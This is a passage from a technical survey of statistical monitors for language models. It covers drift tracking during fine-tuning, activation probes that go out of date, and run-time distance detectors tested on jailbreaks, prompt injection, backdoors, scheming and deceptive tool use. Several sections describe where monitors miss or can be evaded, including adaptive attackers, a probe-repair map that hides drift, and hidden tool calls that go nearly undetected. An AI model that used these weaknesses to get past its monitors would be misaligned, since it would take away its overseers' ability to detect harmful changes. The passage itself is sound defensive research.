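| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model | 0% | 7.4% |
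| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| A model that was already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, drift levelled off within ten steps instead of about 60. The monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its predictions were too low. An alarm threshold of 3.5 percent would have reduced the misses to 8.9 percent, although the researchers found that threshold using the test labels. Calibrating the monitor on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the misses for that model to 16.4 percent.

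Recalibration did not solve the problem for models that were already misaligned. At one of the better settings, which counted a checkpoint as dangerous only above a 22 percent misalignment rate, the monitor missed 21 percent of dangerous checkpoints and had a 10 percent false alarm rate. This is probably because it measures change from the starting point. Control charts have the same weakness when Phase I includes bad behaviour.

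Using more readings sometimes made the results worse. In harmless fine-tuning runs of 626 steps, drift kept accumulating, and an alarm based on the main axis alone went off at about 69 percent of checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps, and some long harmless runs for calibration, reduced this to at most 2.8 percent in any model. The revised alarm also caught every dangerous checkpoint in runs of the same length on risky financial advice. But a similar classifier that used all seven readings and the step number raised false alarms at 95 percent of LLaMA's harmless checkpoints.

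### What a control chart would have needed

This monitor can't detect a pure covariance shift because it averages over the prompts, but the 115 separate reading vectors would be enough for a covariance chart. If the correlation between one pair of readings fell from 0.8 to zero and nothing else changed, Alt's statistic would be around 290 or more. The limit for independent prompts is about 53, but because the prompts are the same every time, the real limit would have to come from harmless training runs. The sports experiment would be a natural test, since it has 12 harmless runs and 12 dangerous ones on the same prompts.

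A random forest also needs labelled examples of misalignment, whereas a control chart needs only normal data. Each of the forest's predictions is an average of misalignment rates seen in calibration, so the alarm can never go off if none of those rates exceeded 6 percent. In a further test, the researchers removed all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from calibration. This left no dangerous examples for Qwen and Gemma, and their monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint. The forest's success on financial advice therefore depended heavily on its training on bad medical advice.

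A control chart would not have this limitation, but the study has too few normal runs to build one. Each model has only three runs on the mathematics problems, and a covariance matrix estimated from three drift vectors has no inverse when there are seven readings. Not all of those runs were normal either, since nine of Mistral's checkpoints from them exceeded the 6 percent threshold. A chart would probably also raise an alarm for the safe sports stories, because it detects unusual drift whether or not the drift is harmful.

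### Single directions during training

Other studies have followed one direction at a time. Anthropic reports that persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up can reveal personality shifts during training. The vectors also helped predict, before training, which datasets would induce which traits. In real chat logs, they flagged some problematic examples that a language model used as a judge had missed.

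Wang and colleagues compared 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. The feature they call "toxic persona" had the most control over misalignment. The average increase in its activity separated misaligned from aligned models, and sometimes appeared before the behavioural test found any misalignment. But the researchers had selected features that rose in misaligned models, and this selection produced some of the separation.

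Nadaf's experiments suggest why directions fixed before training can detect the effect. He had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical text under instructions that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and used this to extract a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four unrelated domains. The four subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical defence. These results, from one model, support monitoring several directions rather than one.

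Drift can also build up from examples that look meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences written by another model with a hidden trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to give malicious answers. They measured drift with log-probabilities instead of activations. How strongly an example reflected the trait only weakly predicted the effect of a single update, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, how strongly a group of examples reflected the trait on average correlated with total drift at 0.77 to 0.85, although each figure rests on only ten runs. This pattern favours charts that combine data from successive checkpoints, such as MEWMA, over charts that use each checkpoint alone.

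The same researchers then penalised the model during training whenever this drift left a band based on baseline variation. Malicious answers fell from 29.6 to 6.5 percent. The band resembles a pair of control limits, but a reading inside it is weaker evidence that nothing else has changed when training has pushed the reading to stay there.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, which supports monitoring with neutral prompts. They also found that misalignment usually rises as training loss falls, which seems to conflict with the poor result for training loss in the table above. The results probably differ because their study compared runs on the same dataset, whereas the monitor had to generalize from some datasets to others, and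 the same loss can correspond to different levels of misalignment on different datasets.

### When fixed directions go out of date

Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents a trait, so a fixed direction may gradually stop measuring it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged after various updates. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of cases, but LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43 percent. Probes for personal information degraded most, and those related to refusal degraded least.

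Longer training can do more damage. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the fixed probe's decline therefore occurred because the probe was out of date.

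Some directions can be used to steer a model for much longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors after about 0.22 percent of a model's pretraining, and they still steered the finished chat model. But a direction that still steers a model may no longer give readings on the same scale. Nghiem and colleagues' regression can tolerate such changes if they recur in every run, but an operator who takes a lower "harmlessness" reading to mean that the model is less harmless could still be misled.

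Dingeto restored the probes' accuracy without new labels by fitting a linear map with an offset from the new activations back to the old ones on the same inputs. Duan also repaired all 111 affected probes in a test of label-free realignment. But this repair could hide the change a drift monitor is meant to detect. If an operator fitted a map like Dingeto's by least squares on the 115 monitoring prompts, the mapped activations would have exactly the same average as the original ones, and all seven drift readings would return to zero, however misaligned the model had become.

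## Run-time detectors that measure joint distance in activations

Run-time detectors check each prompt or conversation while the model is in use, whereas Nghiem and colleagues compare saved versions of a model on a fixed set of prompts. Several run-time detectors compute a Mahalanobis distance on activations, which makes them similar to a multivariate chart on value readings.

### The same statistic on thousands of variables

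To build such a detector, researchers record an activation h for each of many normal conversations, estimate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ_h, and score each new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance from μ. The square of this score is T² with activation coordinates in place of value readings, and the detector's threshold is the control limit. T² also equals the largest value that

`(w'(h − μ))² / (w'Σ_h w)`

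can take over all directions w. It is therefore the squared number of standard deviations between h and the mean, measured in the direction where h is most unusual. Value readings cover only some of these directions, so T² on the readings can never exceed T² on the activation they come from.

The activation detector is still worse at finding a joint shift in the readings, because its limit has to allow for ordinary variation in every other direction. Suppose a change moves the mean by a squared distance of 20, and ten value readings capture all of it. With normal data and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, T² flags about 74 percent of conversations when computed on the ten readings, but fewer than 2 percent when computed on all 4,096 coordinates. But the activation detector can also detect changes that no probe measures.

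Researchers monitored neural networks this way before large language models became common. *Failing Loudly* (2018) reduced the dimension of the data, then used two-sample tests to check whether two samples came from the same distribution. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, 2020) reduced embeddings from a classifier's second-to-last layer to a single variable and monitored it over time. Malinovskaya and colleagues published their rank-based charts in 2023.

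### Distance as a supplement to a safety classifier

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether a Mahalanobis distance helps a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Guard models may miss kinds of misbehaviour that their training examples don't include. To create such gaps, the researchers trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested the models on those seven. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

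They estimated the mean and covariance from the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe training conversations. The combined score was the guard model's own score plus a weight times the distance. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1 percent of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations flagged when the base model was Gemma 2 9B.

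| Type of unsafe conversation | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
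| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The averages include the familiar conversations. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, they are 31.3 and 38.1 percent. Adding the distance raised the overall average for all six base models, by between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7 percent when combined with the distance and a second measure of unusual text, slightly above the 36.0 percent that a model with 32 billion parameters averaged without either.

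Deceptive tool use remained almost undetected, although it is probably the failure in the table that an operator would most want to catch. Feng and colleagues note that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. If the guard model's activations contain almost no information about whether the assistant hid a tool call, no covariance matrix can recover it.

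The choice of activation mattered as much as the choice of statistic. The combined monitor reached only 39.3 percent when the researchers averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens instead of using the last one, and 39.4 percent when they used last-token activations from the original pretrained model. The gain also depended on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the distance added only 1.2 points.

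The combined monitor's worst result was on harmless text. It flagged 98.4 percent of 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. The alternative measure of unusual text, perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability, raised average detection to 43.1 percent and flagged 10.9 percent of the Swahili conversations. On this evidence, perplexity provides most of the benefit with far fewer false alarms on unfamiliar languages.

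Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline reduced false alarms to 7.6 percent and left average detection at 44.8 percent. A few examples can have a large effect because they increase the baseline variance in the direction that separates Swahili from the other text, and T² divides by that variance. The extra variance could also make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect. The detection average wouldn't show this because it covers only the original test sets.

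### One score per layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of variables before they compute T². Their detector uses activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output. For each layer, it subtracts the activations before the layer from those after it, standardises each coordinate of the difference, and records the length of the resulting vector. This step ignores correlations between coordinates.

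The detector then standardises the layer scores (28 to 48, depending on the model) and computes their Mahalanobis distance. It estimates the covariance matrix from 200 clean examples, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. With 32 layers the matrix has only 528 distinct entries, so 200 examples are at least a plausible baseline.

The main test used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears. The researchers ran 14 combinations of task and attack on each of four models and compared the pooled score with a detector that used only the third-from-last layer. "Missed" is the share of triggered inputs that still produced the hidden behaviour.

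| Model | Missed, all layers pooled | False alarms, pooled | Missed, one layer | False alarms, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.4% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.6% | 8.2% | 10.7% |

Min and colleagues report miss rates of 4.2 percent for Llama and 1.3 percent for the larger Qwen model after excluding one combination from each. In the excluded cases, about 77 percent of triggered inputs went undetected. The excluded Llama model already showed the hidden behaviour on clean inputs, so its baseline included the fault, and the larger Qwen model failed in the same way. An operator would not know to exclude such a model, so the figures in the table are more realistic.

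The same detector flagged 62 to 100 percent of jailbreak prompts, depending on the model and the kind of jailbreak. It flagged 27 to 92 percent of harmful requests that weren't written to get around safety training. In tests of prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the model processes, it flagged every planted text instruction and 43 to 100 percent of planted code.

False alarms are the main drawback. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, already far above the 0.27 percent of a conventional chart, and got averages of 12 to 22 percent across the three kinds of threat. They attribute the excess to sampling variation in 200 examples. A systematic cause is also plausible, because the rate exceeded 10 percent in 53 of the 56 backdoor combinations. They set the threshold by leaving out one example at a time, but re-estimated only the covariance between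 layers. If the means and standard deviations of the coordinates still included the example left out, its score would be slightly too low, and so would the threshold. The baseline also has to match the inputs being monitored, because general instructions did not work as a baseline for email or coding questions.

### What the layer scores localise

Checking the layers one by one shows roughly where a deviation occurs. Jailbreaks usually caused the largest deviations in the first few layers, prompt injections in the middle layers and backdoors in later ones. Each layer's score is a single-variable check, so it avoids the smearing that affects contribution plots. Taking differences between layers also helps, because a deviation that a layer passes on unchanged cancels out.

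This pattern isn't reliable enough to identify a threat. Text instructions planted in coding questions caused their largest shifts in late layers in three of the four models. The best layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, and in Llama it was in the middle third of the network for half of the combinations. A deviation in a late layer could therefore come from a backdoor or a prompt injection. An unusual layer also doesn't show which value or behaviour has changed, whereas an unusual value reading is at least labelled with a value.

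Pooling sometimes hid a strong signal. For one backdoor in Llama, the pooled score missed 30 percent of triggered inputs, while the third-from-last layer alone missed 0.5 percent, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. T² dilutes a change confined to one variable, as in the earlier example of ten readings. With 32 independent layer scores and 10 percent false alarms, T² misses a shift of three standard deviations in one layer about 59 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for a chart of that layer alone.

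But an operator has to know which layer to chart. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the third-from-last layer missed 70 percent of triggered inputs for one backdoor, while the pooled score missed none. The pooled score was also harder to evade. Against attackers who knew how the detector worked, the single layer missed 35 to 98.5 percent at a moderate setting, and the pooled score missed 0 to 15.5 percent. At the strongest setting, the pooled score missed up to 76.5 percent. A reasonable compromise would be to run both, with wider limits to keep false alarms down. Lowry and colleagues give the same advice for charts with and without memory.

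### One odd input or a lasting change

All these results concern individual inputs. A detector can be good at flagging odd conversations and still be of little use for telling whether the model has changed since last month. Neither MOOD nor the test by Min and colleagues compares a model with its earlier version. MOOD takes its activations from the guard model, which reads the finished conversation, so a change inside the deployed model affects them only if it alters the text. Min and colleagues use the deployed model's own activations, but they compute the baseline from the same model, which may itself be compromised.

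An operator could still use such a detector to look for lasting changes by charting the share of inputs it flags. If it normally flags 15 percent, the expected number of flags among 10,000 independent conversations is 1,500, with a standard deviation of 36. A rise to 17 percent would add 200 flags, more than five standard deviations. The detector can therefore reveal a trend even if its false-alarm rate is too high for blocking users. Estimating the normal share takes a large baseline, because an estimate from 200 conversations has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. An increase in Swahili-speaking users would also raise the share, so a fixed panel of prompts is useful here too.

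The same distinction helps explain a negative result. Min and colleagues' score barely predicted wrong answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.58. In Llama, though, the layer scores varied more for questions that the model answered wrongly, with 1.73 times the variance on average in the eight layers where the difference was significant. The researchers conclude that their score detects displacement but not dispersion, and suggest testing the covariance structure in future work.

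T² responds to greater variance, but any one question provides only weak evidence of it. If a normally distributed score has 1.73 times its usual variance, its squared distance from the mean separates individual cases from usual ones with an AUC of only 0.59. In a batch of 100 independent questions, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 14 percent, so a 73 percent increase is about five standard errors. Selecting only significant layers probably exaggerates the increase, but a covariance chart on batches would detect it much better than a score for each question.

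### Comparing whole batches

Two-sample tests are designed for batches. Gao, Liang and Guestrin use one to check whether a company's interface still serves the model it advertises, or a compressed, watermarked or fine-tuned version. They compare samples of text, so the user needs no access to activations. The tests that worked well measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

`MMD² = mean k(x, x') + mean k(y, y') − 2 × mean k(x, y)`

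Here x and x' are different observations from the reference sample, and y and y' are different ones from the new sample. The kernel k measures how similar two observations are. A common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart, at a rate set by its width. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by sampling error, so MMD² is close to zero.

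Such a test can detect covariance shifts in value readings without a covariance matrix. In the two-reading example, with a kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.12 after the correlation flips from 0.8 to −0.8 and 0.036 after it falls to zero. Both values are well above the sampling error, which is about 0.008 with 100 conversations in each sample. But if the correlation rises to 0.95, MMD² is only 0.004. With a kernel of width 0.3, MMD² for that change is 2.7 times the sampling error. Alt's chart easily detects the same change with a batch of the same size, so a covariance chart remains the better choice for roughly normal readings.

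*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a two-sample test to hidden-state activations. The test is meant to detect attacks spread over many prompts that each look acceptable, even when harmless traffic dilutes the evidence. It needs only a reference sample without attacks. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

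This test also returns the features in activation space that distinguish the new batch, which makes it the nearest equivalent here to a contribution plot. The features separated the jailbreaks into two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one for prompts with elaborate framing and one for direct requests. Both directions also appeared in harmless data. A feature found this way may not correspond to any named value, so an operator would still have to interpret it. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses a similar approach, with a few Gaussian kernels that move towards the regions where a sample differs most from its reference. It found significant anomalies in representations with thousands of dimensions.

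### Changes that leave the covariance intact

Some joint shifts don't alter the covariance matrix. Suppose honesty and harmlessness readings are uncorrelated at baseline, but after an update they have a correlation of 0.8 in half of all conversations and −0.8 in the other half. The overall correlation is still zero, and the covariance matrix is unchanged. Alt's expression stays at zero, apart from sampling error. A T² chart does slightly better, alarming about once in 90 points instead of 370, because extreme combinations become more common. The mean of T⁴, known as Mardia's kurtosis, rises from 8 to 10.6.

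Persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points, is one proposed way to find such changes. As *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) explains, the method connects any two points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear or disappear. These distances form a summary that one can compare between batches.

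Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* compares eight such features with six conventional tests, using two datasets and two embedding models. When the arrangement of the text embeddings changed but their mean did not, the best feature, which was based on clusters, reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best conventional test. Conventional tests were better at detecting changes in the mix of subtopics, and every method was only moderately successful at detecting changes in writing style.

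Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, is more sceptical of homology. He tested windows of 200 embeddings, including some with changes that preserve the covariance. Detection depended heavily on how he summarised the homology. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, one summary detected 75 percent of these changes and another detected none. Kurtosis worked at least as well where homology succeeded, and homology took 116 times as much computation. Only MMD with a suitable kernel width still worked against an adversary that had optimised its changes to evade the mean, covariance, local density and kurtosis.

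The best kernel width was close to the spatial scale of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12. This fits the earlier example, in which the difference between two merging readings has a standard deviation of 0.32 and a kernel of width 0.3 works better than one of width 1. It may also explain some of the disagreement, because an MMD test with an unsuitable width is a weak baseline. Kaleche's results favour adding kurtosis or a kernel test to a covariance chart before trying persistent homology. Both studies used text embeddings, so neither shows how often a change in a model's values would preserve the covariance.

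### Covariance within a single response

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, known as its spectrum, while a model writes. It combines activations from several layers over a sliding window of tokens, summarises the eigenvalues in 22 features, and feeds these to a small recurrent network that labels the response. The features include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, and the spectrum's distance from the one that pure noise would produce.

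With the best version of the network, AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinated answers and from 0.85 to 0.96 for questions from an unfamiliar domain. The advantage over simpler methods was sometimes tiny. On LLaMa-7B, *EigenTrack* reached 0.924 for unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.920 for a plain cosine distance. *EigenTrack* also learned from labelled examples of both classes, which the cosine distance did not need. The researchers labelled answers as hallucinated when the question had nothing to do with the passage provided, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise mismatched questions.

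Eigenvalues would be a poor choice for monitoring value readings because, like the determinant and the trace, they stay the same when a correlation flips from 0.8 to −0.8. The formula in *EigenTrack* doesn't subtract the window's mean, so a change in the average activation can also change the spectrum.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the activations of a prompt's tokens with those of the response without using a covariance matrix. The test pools the two sets and counts the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is another prompt token. A high count means that the response occupies a different region from the prompt. The test was competitive with kernel-based methods at detecting hallucinations. Both methods detect a change within one response, so an operator would have to chart their output over many responses to detect a change in the model.

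### Monitors in deployed products

Companies have moved towards using activation probes on all their traffic. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs for production-ready probes that month. In both, small probes screen every query, and a language model that uses more compute examines only the queries they flag. The probes add almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. However, they classify misuse and don't measure whether a set of values still moves together.

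Their scores would also need care on a control chart. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes that read text as it arrives often depend on a few high-scoring tokens. A sensitive chemical or biological term in a harmless text can trigger a false alarm. Scores like these probably have a long upper tail, so control limits based on a normal distribution would be too tight.

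*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a drift monitor in a product with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the system works with structured descriptions of queries instead of the queries themselves. It calibrates its drift score by permutation, reshuffling the data to learn what differences arise by chance. When it generates synthetic queries to match current traffic, it preserves dependencies between the features. The monitoring is multivariate and large-scale, but it tracks what users ask, so an alarm would not show that the model had changed.

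None of these deployed systems uses a multivariate chart of value readings. A company that already runs probes on every query could add one with little extra work by training probes for values and storing each conversation's full reading vector. By the earlier estimate, about 550 independent conversations would provide a first baseline for ten values.
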